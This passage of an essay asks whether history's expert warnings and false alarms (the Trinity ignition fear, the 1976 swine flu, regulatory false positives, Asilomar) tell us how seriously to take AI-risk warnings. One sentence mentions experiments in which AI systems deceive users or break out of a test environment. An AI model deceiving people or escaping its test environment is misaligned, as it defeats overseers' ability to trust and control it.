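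In a comment on Aird's post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that what matters is how open AI research will be when the decisive advances come. He expected it to be closed by then, so that only insiders would have advance warning unless progress was slow enough for others to follow the trend. Later events partly support him. In 2023, for example, OpenAI would not disclose even the size of GPT-4. But companies still sell most of the systems they build, so outsiders can watch AI improve, which nobody outside the Manhattan Project could do with the bomb.

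### What four cases can show

Aird also argued that, even if all four stories are accurate, they are only four of the many predictions people have made about technology, and probably not typical ones. He guessed that Ord and Yudkowsky had either searched for failed forecasts or learned of these from people who had. In that case, the stories show only that someone looking for experts' mistakes could find four, which Aird thought almost as likely if experts are right 99 per cent of the time as if they are right 1 per cent of the time. The earlier likelihood calculation for disasters uses the same reasoning.

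He also noticed that Ord, Yudkowsky and Russell all drew on the same cases, and wondered whether clear examples were hard to find. He called this weak evidence, since the three had probably influenced one another. Newcomb's article suggests that better examples exist.

The stories are still useful as existence proofs. Aird accepted that they count against anyone who assumes experts are almost certainly right, and he thought many people assume this.

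One commenter defended small samples, arguing that if you have no idea what a jelly baby weighs, weighing just one tells you a great deal. Aird agreed but was more worried about how Ord and Yudkowsky had found their cases.

Kokotajlo gave a better answer: if there have been only 100 important technological advances, and nuclear weapons and aeroplanes are two of them, then at least 2 per cent of important advances took almost the whole world by surprise, however the examples were chosen. He thought both might be in the top 20, which would make the minimum 10 per cent for that group. Aird called this a good point that he had not considered.

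The argument works because Kokotajlo says how large the pool is, but it needs both cases to be real surprises. The aeroplane is a doubtful case because Samuel Langley, with US War Department money, publicly tried and failed to launch a piloted one nine days before the Wrights flew. If only the bomb counts, the minimum falls to 1 per cent of the top 100, or 5 per cent of the top 20. The pool may also be selective, since people may rank the bomb so highly partly because it came as a shock.

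### A wider sample of technological jumps

Kokotajlo also suggested a less biased sample, from a study he had helped to write. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group updated until 2020, he and his colleagues looked for sudden jumps in 38 measures of technological progress, such as the length of the longest bridge span. They used the following method:

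1. They searched for possible jumps, asked other people for suggestions, and collected historical figures for each measure.
2. They estimated how fast the measure had been improving before each new figure.
3. They worked out how many years early the new figure had arrived. If a measure stood at 600 five years ago and was rising by 2 a year, a figure of 800 today represents 100 years of progress in 5 years, which is a jump of 95 years.
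4. They recorded jumps of more than 10 years, and classed those of at least 100 years as large.
5. They judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out. If so, they called the jump robust.

| | All jumps over 10 years | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Measures with at least one, out of 38 | 20 (53%) | 15 (39%) | 16 (42%) | 12 (32%) |

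The invention of nuclear weapons was one of the ten events that caused the 14 large and robust jumps. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of about 7,000 years of progress, although it found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar.

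Flight fits the pessimists' story less well. The aircraft speed record did not jump by more than ten years' worth of progress until 1956, and that jump was worth only 19 years. But one of the ten events was John Alcock and Arthur Brown's non-stop Atlantic crossing in 1919, at about four times the speed of the fastest liners. Grace points out that aeroplanes had been improving steadily in speed and range. They could not affect the Atlantic crossing record until they could fly the whole way, and by then they were much faster than ships. She thinks someone who watched the trends in rocket speed could have predicted a similar jump when intercontinental missiles arrived in 1957.

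A jump on a graph therefore did not necessarily surprise people. Kokotajlo said it would be interesting to find out how surprised people were by each jump, but the study did not measure this, so it cannot show how often experts wrongly dismiss a technology.

The sample is not random either. The researchers looked for measures that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they describe the 32 per cent as something like an upper limit for technology in general. But they also published the cases where they didn't find the jump they were looking for, which anecdotes tend to leave out. Penicillin caused no jump of more than ten years in American deaths from syphilis. Chess programs and image recognition both improved smoothly, even when the image recognition program AlexNet won a famous victory in 2012.

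### The atmosphere and the Trinity test

Another popular anecdote is wrong. In 2026 Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on the petition "Pacing the Frontier" that the Manhattan Project had thought it might ignite all the oxygen in the atmosphere, but had run its test anyway. He feared that competition with China would lead AI developers to take similar risks. Many people know the story from Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer*, in which the scientist in charge tells the project's general that the chances are "near zero".

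In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion could start nuclear fusion in the air. The physicists worried mainly about nitrogen, which makes up most of the atmosphere and has a less stable nucleus than oxygen. If two nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough to overcome their electrical repulsion, they can fuse and release millions of times as much energy as a chemical reaction between two molecules. If that energy made more nitrogen fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

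Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, soon found mistakes in Teller's reasoning. Emil Konopinski, C. Marvin and Teller himself set out a detailed argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report from 1946:

1. They deliberately exaggerated the energy that fusion would produce. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they collided with enough energy to overcome their repulsion. Later measurements suggest that the true rate is at most about half as high.
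2. They calculated how much energy the hot air would lose. At such temperatures electrons break free from atoms, and they emit radiation when they pass close to nuclei. That radiation carries energy away without making nitrogen fuse.
3. They compared the two. At lower temperatures the losses were thousands of times larger than the gains. The ratio fell as the temperature rose, but never below 1.6, and a further way for electrons to lose energy to light made the real margin wider.
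4. They considered whether a bomb could heat enough air to begin with. The helium nuclei from the reaction travel about 57 metres through air, so a ball of air with roughly that radius would have to be hot throughout. At ten billion degrees, the particles in it would contain several hundred thousand times the energy of the Trinity bomb.

Konopinski and his colleagues assumed that nitrogen would react very readily, which guarded against the kind of mistake later made about lithium in the Castle Bravo bomb.

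The report appeared a year after the Trinity test of July 1945, so it does not by itself establish what people knew beforehand, and participants' later accounts conflict. Arthur Compton said in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been above about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Bethe wrote in 1976 that it had never been a question of probability, because ignition was impossible. The report supports Bethe more than Compton, as it compares energy gains and losses and gives no odds. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, wrote after the test that the flash lasted so long that he thought for a moment the atmosphere had caught fire. In 1946 Konopinski and his colleagues still called "further work on the subject highly desirable", because their argument was complicated and they had little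 experimental data.

Zhao's version requires much more than some doubt about a complicated calculation. The physicists had identified the danger about three years before the test, and Bethe had found that the reaction would not spread. Because the gamble Zhao describes did not happen, his story cannot serve even as a single example of one, and people should stop using it. The story of Rutherford's remark is less flawed, because it is true but unrepresentative. A speaker can still use it to show that a great physicist publicly dismissed atomic power twelve years before Hiroshima, but not to show how often experts make such mistakes. Fact-checking each story cannot correct a one-sided list if all the stories are true.

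Told accurately, the episode is a false alarm that physicists settled by calculation. Pessimists can still draw a lesson from it, because the Los Alamos physicists could compare the energy gained with the energy lost, but nobody knows how to do a similar calculation for advanced AI.

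## Health and environmental false alarms

Physicists could use a calculation to settle the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but warnings about foods, chemicals and diseases usually take years of evidence to settle, and some stay unresolved for decades. These warnings matter to the AI debate because AI risk pessimists want governments to act before the evidence is complete, and a list of disasters doesn't show how often such action proves unnecessary. If it rarely does, pessimists omit few cases by leaving out false alarms.

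Regulators call the idea behind early action the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration, quoted in the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, says that where serious or irreversible harm threatens, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Critics reply that a government following this rule will waste money and lives on imaginary dangers. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, checked 88 claims that this had happened and accepted only four.

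### How the researchers judged the 88 cases

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a collection of case studies about early warnings that people had ignored. Its editors had also asked industry for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but found none of the replies suitable. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the agency's 2013 sequel, addressed this gap and printed the full list of 88 cases.

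They looked for what they call regulatory false positives. A case had to meet two conditions:

1. A regulator suspected a risk and took measures to reduce it, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label. A decision to do more research did not count.
2. Later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the regulated activity did not pose the suspected risk. They took this term from the UN's climate panel, where it meant a confidence of 67 to 95 per cent.

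To find candidates, the researchers searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They then compared each claim with the conclusions of international scientific panels or, where no panel had reported, with those of national agencies and journal articles. They usually rejected a claim if the experts disagreed with one another.

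| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain, PCBs, second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms, breast implants |
| No regulation followed | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism, coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| "Too narrow a definition of risk" | 7 | Nuclear power, hair dyes and cancer |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
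| False positive | 4 | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, Southern corn leaf blight |

The critics counted global warming and damage to the ozone layer as false alarms, though both were real. Some had also written that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, but a federal research programme reported in 1996 that it had harmed spruce and fir forests at high elevations.

The response to nitrites in cured meat, which critics had listed as a scare, was a little-noticed success. Nitrites protect the meat from the bacteria that cause botulism, but in the body they can form nitrosamines, which cause cancer. American officials decided against a ban in 1978. They made producers use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C, or a similar chemical, that stops nitrosamines from forming. Within a year, nearly all bacon was free of measurable nitrosamines, and botulism did not return.

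### The 1976 swine flu programme

Of the four remaining cases, swine flu did the most harm. In January 1976, influenza broke out among recruits at Fort Dix, a New Jersey army base of about 19,000 people (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006, *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*). One soldier died after a forced march. Laboratories identified a virus related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 546,000 Americans according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*. Blood tests showed that the Fort Dix virus had infected about 200 men, but *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, a memoir by the then director of a federal research institute, describes most of the illness as mild.

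Hansen and Tickner give four reasons why experts were alarmed anyway:

- New flu strains had tended to appear in small numbers late in one season and return as an epidemic in the next.
- No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic.
- Some researchers thought that major epidemics came every eleven years, since the United States had had them in 1946, 1957 and 1968.
- Others thought that dangerous strains returned after 60 or 70 years, and 1918 was nearly 60 years ago.

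The eleven-year cycle was poor evidence, because three dates give only two intervals and a third would have ended in 1979, not 1976. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza researcher, had nevertheless put the idea in the New York Times on 13 February 1976, the day he heard about the Fort Dix virus. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) quotes a 2005 article in the same newspaper that again suggested a pandemic might be due. The next pandemic came in 2009, 41 years after the previous one.

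The government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. According to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, nobody at the meeting thought the virus was as dangerous as the one of 1918, although journalists were making the comparison, and there was no evidence either way about a pandemic. One adviser proposed making the vaccine and storing it until a clearer sign appeared. The minutes record no real discussion of this. By some accounts, David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), discussed the idea with a few members during a break, and they rejected it because people would fall ill before the vaccine reached them. They were thinking of 1957, when only about a quarter of the doses had been given before the epidemic arrived.

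Sencer then recommended buying enough vaccine for everyone. President Gerald Ford called in the country's leading experts on 24 March, and they unanimously agreed, though several felt he had already decided. Ford asked Congress for $135 million. Two studies later suggested the virus was less dangerous than feared. British researchers gave it to six volunteers, and four had minor symptoms. Monkeys also became only mildly ill.

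Vaccination began in October, and more than 40 million people had received the vaccine by mid-December. The CDC then suspended the programme because of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can paralyse and sometimes kill. It had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. The disease struck about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people and fewer than one in a million others. At those rates, there would be 200 to 400 cases among 40 million vaccinated people, compared with fewer than 40 among the same number of unvaccinated people. The pandemic never came, and *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* notes that nobody ever isolated this virus outside Fort Dix.

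The swine flu vaccination programme cost about $124 million, and more than 4,100 lawsuits added roughly $100 million in compensation and legal costs. In February 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, had to decide whether to release the remaining stocks of flu vaccine, and he asked two Harvard professors to find out what had gone wrong. Their report, *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg 1978), is still the standard account.

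### A wrong decision or an unlucky one

A failed prediction does not by itself make the decision wrong, for the same reason that Fermi's 10 per cent was not a blunder. Whether the programme was worth its price depended on how likely a pandemic was. The 1968 pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the economy $3.9 billion. If mass vaccination would have halved a loss of that size, a programme costing $135 million would pay for itself at any chance of a pandemic above about 7 per cent. At the roughly $225 million the programme finally cost, the threshold is about 12 per cent. For a pandemic like that of 1957, which cost $7 billion, both thresholds fall by nearly half.

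Nobody knew the true chance, but 12 per cent was not a wild estimate given what experts believed about new strains in March 1976. Hansen and Tickner also doubt that the decision was an overreaction. These points support buying the vaccine, but they do not show that the government had to start injecting it in October, when eight months, including the southern hemisphere's winter, had passed without a case elsewhere. Storing the vaccine would have cost nearly as much but would have avoided the nerve disease.

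Thirty years later, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, Kilbourne still defended immediate vaccination as the best that science could offer in an unprecedented situation. His side has a reasonable argument, because a new strain was expected to cause few or no cases over the summer and then spread faster than anyone could distribute a vaccine. But officials who treat an absence of cases as consistent with the danger need some other sign that would make them stop. The first lesson Neustadt and Fineberg draw in their chapter of *Reflections* is that such a programme needs a basis for review. Ford's government was unlucky in March, but by October its worse mistake was having combined the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to use it, when it could have taken them separately.

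People who want early restrictions on AI can therefore cite swine flu too. It shows that a reasonable precaution can still hurt people, and that it helps to choose measures that can be held in reserve.

### Saccharin, irradiated food and corn blight

Saccharin is an artificial sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats. From 1977, American law required a warning label on foods containing it. Researchers later found that large doses form crystals in rats' urine that irritate the bladder, and that human urine has a different composition. Hansen and Tickner say that scientists still dispute the details, but most now agree that saccharin does not cause this cancer in people. Congress dropped the label in 2000. Because saccharin had stayed on sale, the mistake did relatively little damage.

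Food irradiation kills insects and bacteria with gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams. The FDA approved it for canned bacon in 1963, but withdrew approval in 1968 after a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. The agency approved no further foods until 1983. By then it had reviewed more than 400 animal studies and judged only five good enough to support safety on their own. Researchers could not apply the usual safety margin, because animals refused to eat heavily irradiated food. The World Health Organization (WHO) concluded in 1981 that food irradiated at moderate doses was safe, and later reviews agreed.

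The cost of the delay is uncertain. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that the benefits of irradiation would be 2.2 to 2.8 times its costs. Hansen and Tickner answer that cleaner farms and factories could prevent much of the same food poisoning, and that many shoppers avoided irradiated food even after regulators allowed it.

Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, destroyed about 15 per cent of the American maize crop in 1970. The Department of Agriculture had farmers plant more maize in 1971 in case the blight returned. It did, but it caused far less damage, probably because of the weather, and the harvest set a record.

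The blight case fits the study's definition badly because the fungus was a real danger and planting more maize does not regulate an activity. Swine flu also fits badly, because a virus is not an activity that a regulator can restrict. Both cases were forecasts of a natural event in a particular year. Of the four accepted false positives, only saccharin and irradiation involve a technology that regulators wrongly believed to be harmful, and only those two resemble a mistaken warning about AI.

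### Recounting the 88 cases

Of the list's 88 entries, 28 cite *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997), published by the American Council on Science and Health, which has long campaigned against what it considers bad science in regulation. Its introduction quotes H. L. Mencken on politicians who frighten the public with imaginary hobgoblins. Another fifteen entries cite Steven Milloy, who ran the website JunkScience.com and had a post at the libertarian Cato Institute, according to *Imaginary Hazards, Imaginary Cures* in Issues in Science and Technology. These writers wanted a long list and had little reason to drop weak cases, so many of their claims will probably fail under scrutiny.

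But Hansen and Tickner's definition also makes it hard for a case to count as a false alarm, because it excludes any alarm that no government acted on. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested, from a study of only 12 children, that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine might be linked to autism. Large studies found no such link, ten of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew the interpretation in 2004, and The Lancet retracted the paper in 2010. Hansen and Tickner exclude the case because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. The alarm still led fewer British parents to vaccinate their children, and a measles outbreak around Swansea in 2012 and 2013 infected more than 1,000 people and killed one.

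Hansen and colleagues' definition of a false alarm also excludes overreaction to a real but small risk, even though they describe the critics' complaint as covering both the regulation of non-existent risks and the over-regulation of minor ones. If a government spent a billion dollars to prevent one death, the case would still count as a real risk.

Hansen and Tickner set nuclear power aside for a different reason. John Graham, who oversaw federal regulation under George W. Bush, had argued that the American halt in building reactors left the country dependent on fossil fuels. They respond that critics consider only accidents and radiation and forget radioactive waste, and that utilities were cancelling orders for financial reasons before Three Mile Island. The second point is sound and shows that fear did not cause the halt, but the fear could still have been exaggerated. With food irradiation,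 they could not rule out dangers to workers or from terrorists, so they considered only consumers' health and accepted the case as a false positive. If they had been as strict as they were with nuclear power, they would have accepted only three false positives.

The table shows how the result changes under two looser rules. The first drops the requirement that a regulator acted. The second also leaves out the 32 unresolved cases, since nobody can yet say how they should count.

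| Rule | False alarms | Cases counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own definition | 4 | 88 | 4.5% |
| No regulation required | 15 | 88 | 17% |
| No regulation required, unresolved cases left out | 15 | 56 | 27% |

These recounts slightly overstate the critics' case, because some of the eleven unregulated alarms were true. One concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections, and another Tris, a flame retardant in children's pyjamas that the WHO's cancer agency considers probably carcinogenic and that American officials did try to ban. Without those two, the shares are 15 and 23 per cent, which are still at least three times the original figure, with no change to any scientific judgement.

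*Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) also disputes the scientific judgements. Cox, a specialist in risk analysis, calls the project an excellent idea but objects that the researchers labelled highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He says they sometimes treated a deliberately pessimistic regulatory assumption as a measurement, or a statistical association as a proven cause. He also objects to their using assumed exposures, such as children swallowing contaminated soil, as evidence that the risks of dioxin were real.

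The list gives his objection some support. Its "real" risks include monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that the FDA regards as safe, and Times Beach, a Missouri town that the government bought and emptied in the 1980s because of dioxin. Vernon Houk, the official who had recommended the evacuation, said in 1991 that it had probably been unnecessary, though the WHO's cancer agency later classified the most toxic dioxin as a human carcinogen. If a quarter of the 28 "real" risks were false alarms, the figure in the last row of the table would rise from 27 to 39 per cent.

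Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they say they published the whole list so that anyone could repeat the exercise, and that the main finding should hold with so many cases. It does hold as a finding about the critics, because most of the 88 claims are unproven or wrong whichever rule one uses.

They also explain why regulators make so few mistakes of this kind. Rules take years to pass, companies challenge them in court and hire experts to dispute the evidence, and agencies avoid admitting to problems they would then have to solve. This may well be true, but then the low number comes from a system that seldom acts early, and a more precautionary system would remove some of the obstacles that keep unnecessary rules out. Pessimists who want such a system for AI cannot assume its error rate would stay as low.

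### Unresolved cases since 2013

The 32 unresolved cases could change the result most. If all had proved false, false alarms would make up 47 of the 88 cases. Hansen and Tickner set a demanding standard for calling an alarm false, and they mention that the WHO's cancer agency had placed only one substance in its category for those that probably do not cause cancer.

Mobile phones were their main example. Most studies had found no link with brain tumours, but some small studies and pooled data from Britain and the Nordic countries suggested a higher risk after ten years of use, on the side of the head where people held the phone. The dispute continued, and Skeptic magazine describes a 2020 review by Joel Moskowitz of the University of California, Berkeley, and four Korean researchers as alleging that phones cause tumours.

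Later studies of people have mostly been reassuring. In 2024 Ken Karipidis and colleagues reviewed 63 studies for the WHO and found, with moderate certainty, that mobile phones do not raise the risk of brain cancer, even after ten years or more. But a companion review of animal experiments in 2025 found strong evidence of two kinds of tumour in male rats exposed to radiation like that from phones. Results in rats do not always apply to people, as the saccharin case shows. The scare now looks more likely to be false than it did in 2013, but the researchers' own rule requires agreement among experts, and a few still dissent. If it is false, it would also count as a regulatory false positive in places that acted on it, such as France, which banned phone advertising aimed at children under 14.

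Later findings on other open cases have both weakened and supported concerns about safety. The FDA restricted silicone breast implants in 1992 over fears that they caused immune system diseases. In 1999 a review by the US Institute of Medicine found no convincing evidence of this, and the FDA let the implants back on the general market in 2006. It later linked some implants to a rare lymphoma, which was not part of the original alarm. The list also includes a scare about Teflon. In 2023 the WHO's cancer agency classified PFOA, a chemical long used to make Teflon, as carcinogenic to humans.

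The list wrongly classes the link between mad cow disease (BSE) and its human form as unresolved. More than 170 people in Britain had died of the human disease by 2013, and in the same report the European Environment Agency names BSE among the hazards that are now widely known. An "unresolved" label is therefore not enough reason for an optimist to count a case as a false alarm or for a pessimist to treat it as a real danger awaiting proof.

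### What share of warnings prove false

The 88 cases are a sample of complaints about warnings, not of warnings themselves, so even a perfect recount would not give the rate at which warnings prove false. If governments took 1,000 precautionary measures, critics could publish 88 complaints and a strict examiner could uphold four, whether 40 of the measures were unnecessary or 400. The result depends on which cases the critics noticed and how carefully they chose. Their list omits warnings that everyone accepts as true, such as the one about thalidomide, and false alarms that nobody wrote about.

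Hansen and Tickner go beyond their evidence when they say that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives (real dangers that governments failed to act on). They did not count false negatives. Only five of the 34 case studies in the agency's two reports describe precautionary action. The editors were mostly looking for warnings that people had ignored, so the reports cite cases selectively, as a pessimist's list of disasters does.

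Measuring a false alarm rate requires recording the warnings first and checking the outcomes afterwards. Weather forecasters do this, and *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) reports that about 75 per cent of American tornado warnings are false alarms. The warnings can still be justified, because people lose only a short time in a shelter when one is false.

The nearest equivalent for technology is a book by the sociologist Allan Mazur. He assessed 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971, which Edward Lawless had collected in the 1970s, before the evidence on many of them was in. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book, reports that Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 (42 per cent) false. With only 31 cases, the statistical uncertainty around that percentage runs from about 26 to 59 per cent, and the sample covers only alarms that became news.

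Mazur's result is about nine times the headline figure of 4 in 88, mostly because the definitions differ. Hansen and Tickner took seven of their entries at least partly from his book and accepted none of them as a false positive. In 1959, for example, American officials warned shoppers just before Thanksgiving that some cranberries contained a weedkiller that might cause cancer. The review of Mazur's book calls this a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner consider it unresolved.

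By Mazur's count, false alarms are common enough that leaving them out distorts the record. His count does not support the optimists' premise either, because more than half of the alarms were true. Mazur also warns that acting on a false alarm wastes money, frightens people needlessly and makes regulators less able to deal with the next danger, as the CDC found after 1976.

Mazur found that warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from officials or campaigners. Heavy news coverage made no difference. The research warnings were reports of findings, such as a chemical that caused tumours in a laboratory. Experiments in which AI systems deceive their users or break out of a test environment belong in that group. AI risk pessimists might draw support from Mazur's result because many of those who warn about AI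 are eminent researchers, but an open letter predicting human extinction does not report a research finding, even if such researchers sign it.

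## Technology scares, nanotechnology and earlier warnings about AI

Mazur sorted the 31 warnings he studied into true and false, but classifying the scares that optimists collect requires two more categories, premature and averted. A warning is premature if the danger is real but arrives later than forecast, or with a later technology. It counts as averted if people prevented a harm that would otherwise have occurred. Optimists who quote old scares against AI risk pessimists usually treat all of those scares as false.

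### Coffee houses and railway madness

In December 1675 Charles II ordered England's coffee houses to close, because he thought disaffected people met there to spread false reports about his government. The outcry was so great that he backed down before the order took effect. LeCun has compared fears about AI with the old fears about coffee.

Victorian doctors speculated in medical journals that the jolting and speed of trains injured the brain, and that a passenger who seemed well might turn violent mid-journey. Newspapers wrote about railway madmen, and by-laws made insane people travel in a separate carriage. Experts raised this alarm, the press spread it and officials made clumsy rules, so a sceptic can fairly compare it with the alarm about AI on those points.

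At a New York Times event in December 2024, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo said that people had once believed that everything from trains to electricity would end the world. A supporter of AI safety work looked for such predictions about trains and electricity and found none. Some fears about electricity were reasonable. In October 1889, a New York lineman, John Feeks, died on what should have been a low-voltage telegraph line, and the public demanded that companies bury their wires.

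Pessimists therefore reply that these scares were never rigorous predictions of catastrophe. They are right about coffee, trains and electricity.

### Catastrophes that serious people predicted

The reply fails against some other items on the optimists' lists, many of which are forecasts by eminent people who gave reasons. Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, recalls that the philosopher Bertrand Russell told Playboy in 1963 that humanity might well be extinct by the end of the century, and put the odds at three to one against survival. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* cites a 1964 article in the New Republic which declared that an age of famine had begun. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists pollution, resource depletion and global warming, and concludes that demand for technological apocalypses far exceeds supply.

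Humanity's survival is evidence against Russell's odds, but not overwhelming evidence. On his figures, humanity had a 25 per cent chance of reaching 2000. Somebody who put the danger at 1 per cent gave survival a 99 per cent chance, so survival favours that forecast by about 4 to 1. Historical records also can't show a prediction of extinction coming true, because nobody would be left to write them. marcel2 mentions this problem but considers it less important than the others. Russell's worry also had a real basis. Even CSIS, which calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, accepts that nuclear weapons are a real existential risk.

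Many pessimists think AI differs from the earlier cases because the people who build it are among those warning about it. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) agrees that this is unusual. In the sociologist Stanley Cohen's model of a moral panic, politicians and other outsiders condemn a group, and experts then offer diagnoses and remedies. With AI, the warnings come from the executives and chief scientists of the leading companies. The paper interprets these warnings as marketing, because saying that a product could destroy civilisation implies that it is very powerful.

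The marketing theory may explain what some executives say, but it does not explain Yudkowsky, who has no AI model to sell, or Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. The history of electricity doesn't support it either. Thomas Edison had animals publicly electrocuted to frighten people away from his competitor's alternating current, while insisting that his own direct current was safe.

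Warnings from the people building a technology have some precedent. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* found five cases: the ignition of the atmosphere, recombinant DNA, particle colliders, messages to extraterrestrials, and AI. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He planned to put the result into living bacteria, but other scientists persuaded him not to. In 1974 a committee under Berg asked for a moratorium on some experiments, and biologists observed it even though many disagreed with it. At a conference at Asilomar in California in 1975, scientists agreed to allow most of the research under strict rules and to forbid the most dangerous experiments.

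The experiments proved mostly safe, and regulators gradually relaxed the rules. In 2007 Berg said that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks, but that caution had been sensible because they had no data. This precedent weakens the pessimist argument that the builders' fear is enough to show that a technology is dangerous, since Berg was as well placed as anyone to judge the danger and still overestimated it.

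The collider case shows that even a false alarm can be awkward to dismiss. In 1999 newspapers reported that a new machine at Brookhaven, in New York State, might destroy the planet. The laboratory's director asked a committee of physicists to assess the danger, and they looked mainly at strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched. Cosmic rays had bombarded the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, so the physicists could put an upper limit on the danger, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100 billion depending on their assumptions. A separate group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, calculated a limit of 2 in 100 million and called it safe. The physicist Adrian Kent objected that with six billion people alive, this figure allowed for an expected 120 deaths, and that nobody would approve an experiment certain to kill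 120 people. The figure was an upper limit on the danger and not an estimate of it, so Kent was objecting to how much risk the safety argument left open.

Of the five cases AI Impacts found, three have a clear outcome, and none of those ended in disaster. Three cases are too few to estimate how often such warnings are true. Even if 63 per cent of them were, three warnings chosen at random would all be false 5 per cent of the time.

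### "The Doomers Were Right"

The blogger algon33 answers the optimists differently in *The Doomers Were Right* (2025), arguing that many of the feared changes did happen. In algon33's account, coffee houses became breeding grounds for revolution, machines took textile workers' jobs, and writing reduced the value of a trained memory. The historical record supports some of this. Camille Desmoulins called a Paris crowd to arms outside a café two days before the storming of the Bastille. Britain had roughly 240,000 handloom cotton weavers in the 1820s and only a few thousand by the 1860s.

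The blogger admits that the prophets exaggerated the damage and missed most of the benefits, which in his view made nearly all the changes worthwhile. He adds that this judgement reflects modern values, and that people who prized reciting epics from memory might look at the present and feel they had been right to worry.

The commenter titotal, who also wrote *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, replied with his own list of examples. People had wrongly predicted the Rapture dozens of times, and had wrongly said that *Dungeons & Dragons* would lead players to Satanism. He argued that choosing examples on either side is a very poor way to judge a particular prediction, and that anyone who disputes that people overestimate new threats needs unbiased data. One could also ask the optimists for such data, since they have not shown that false fears outnumber false hopes.

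Another commenter pointed out that algon33's examples are about social or moral decline, whereas AI pessimists predict extinction. That objection is correct, and it also applies to the optimists' examples of coffee and trains.

algon33 also rewords the predictions. He thinks people should have said that coffee shops would foment rebellion, but they said something closer to "coffee shops will destroy society". To score a warning fairly, a critic has to settle on its wording before looking at the outcome. Otherwise, the critic can make most old warnings look true by rewording them, or look false by quoting only the wildest versions.

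### The search for a dataset

marcel2 thought a fair count of past warnings would be worth up to $20,000 in researchers' pay. Besides recording whether the people building a technology feared it, the dataset was to measure rigour, by asking whether each claim could have survived some scrutiny at the time, without hindsight. No such dataset seems to exist yet, although several projects come close.

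- Pessimists Archive has the most material about old fears, but its supporters fund it in the name of "encouraging and defending technological progress".
- The *Techno-Optimism Archive* (2026) is its mirror image, a catalogue of press articles that promised new technologies would solve major social problems.
- Cuth (2026), in *Eighty-two named predictions. Most of them aged badly*, lists dated forecasts made since 1940. Most are missed promises, such as self-driving cars by 2020. Cuth says openly that he collected predictions that had failed, and he has not yet traced most of them to their original sources.
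- MichaelA (2020), in *Database of existential risk estimates*, gathers people's estimates of future catastrophes, not the outcomes of earlier ones.

*Futurist predictions*, by Luu, has the best method of selection. It scores forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Because somebody else drew up the list, Luu could not pick people for their failures. But futurists predict all sorts of things, so his results do not give a false-alarm rate for warnings.

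Anyone compiling a dataset would also have to define what counts as a warning. The economist Jeffrey Miron, in *Will AI Destroy the World?*, claims that catastrophic predictions about technology consistently overestimate the harm. Three of his examples are Clifford Stoll, who dismissed online commerce in 1995, Paul Krugman, who compared the internet's economic effect to the fax machine's, and Steve Ballmer, who expected the iPhone to fail. All three underestimated a technology, as Rutherford did, rather than predicting a catastrophe, so their mistakes fit the pessimists' argument better than Miron's.

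### Self-replicating nanotechnology

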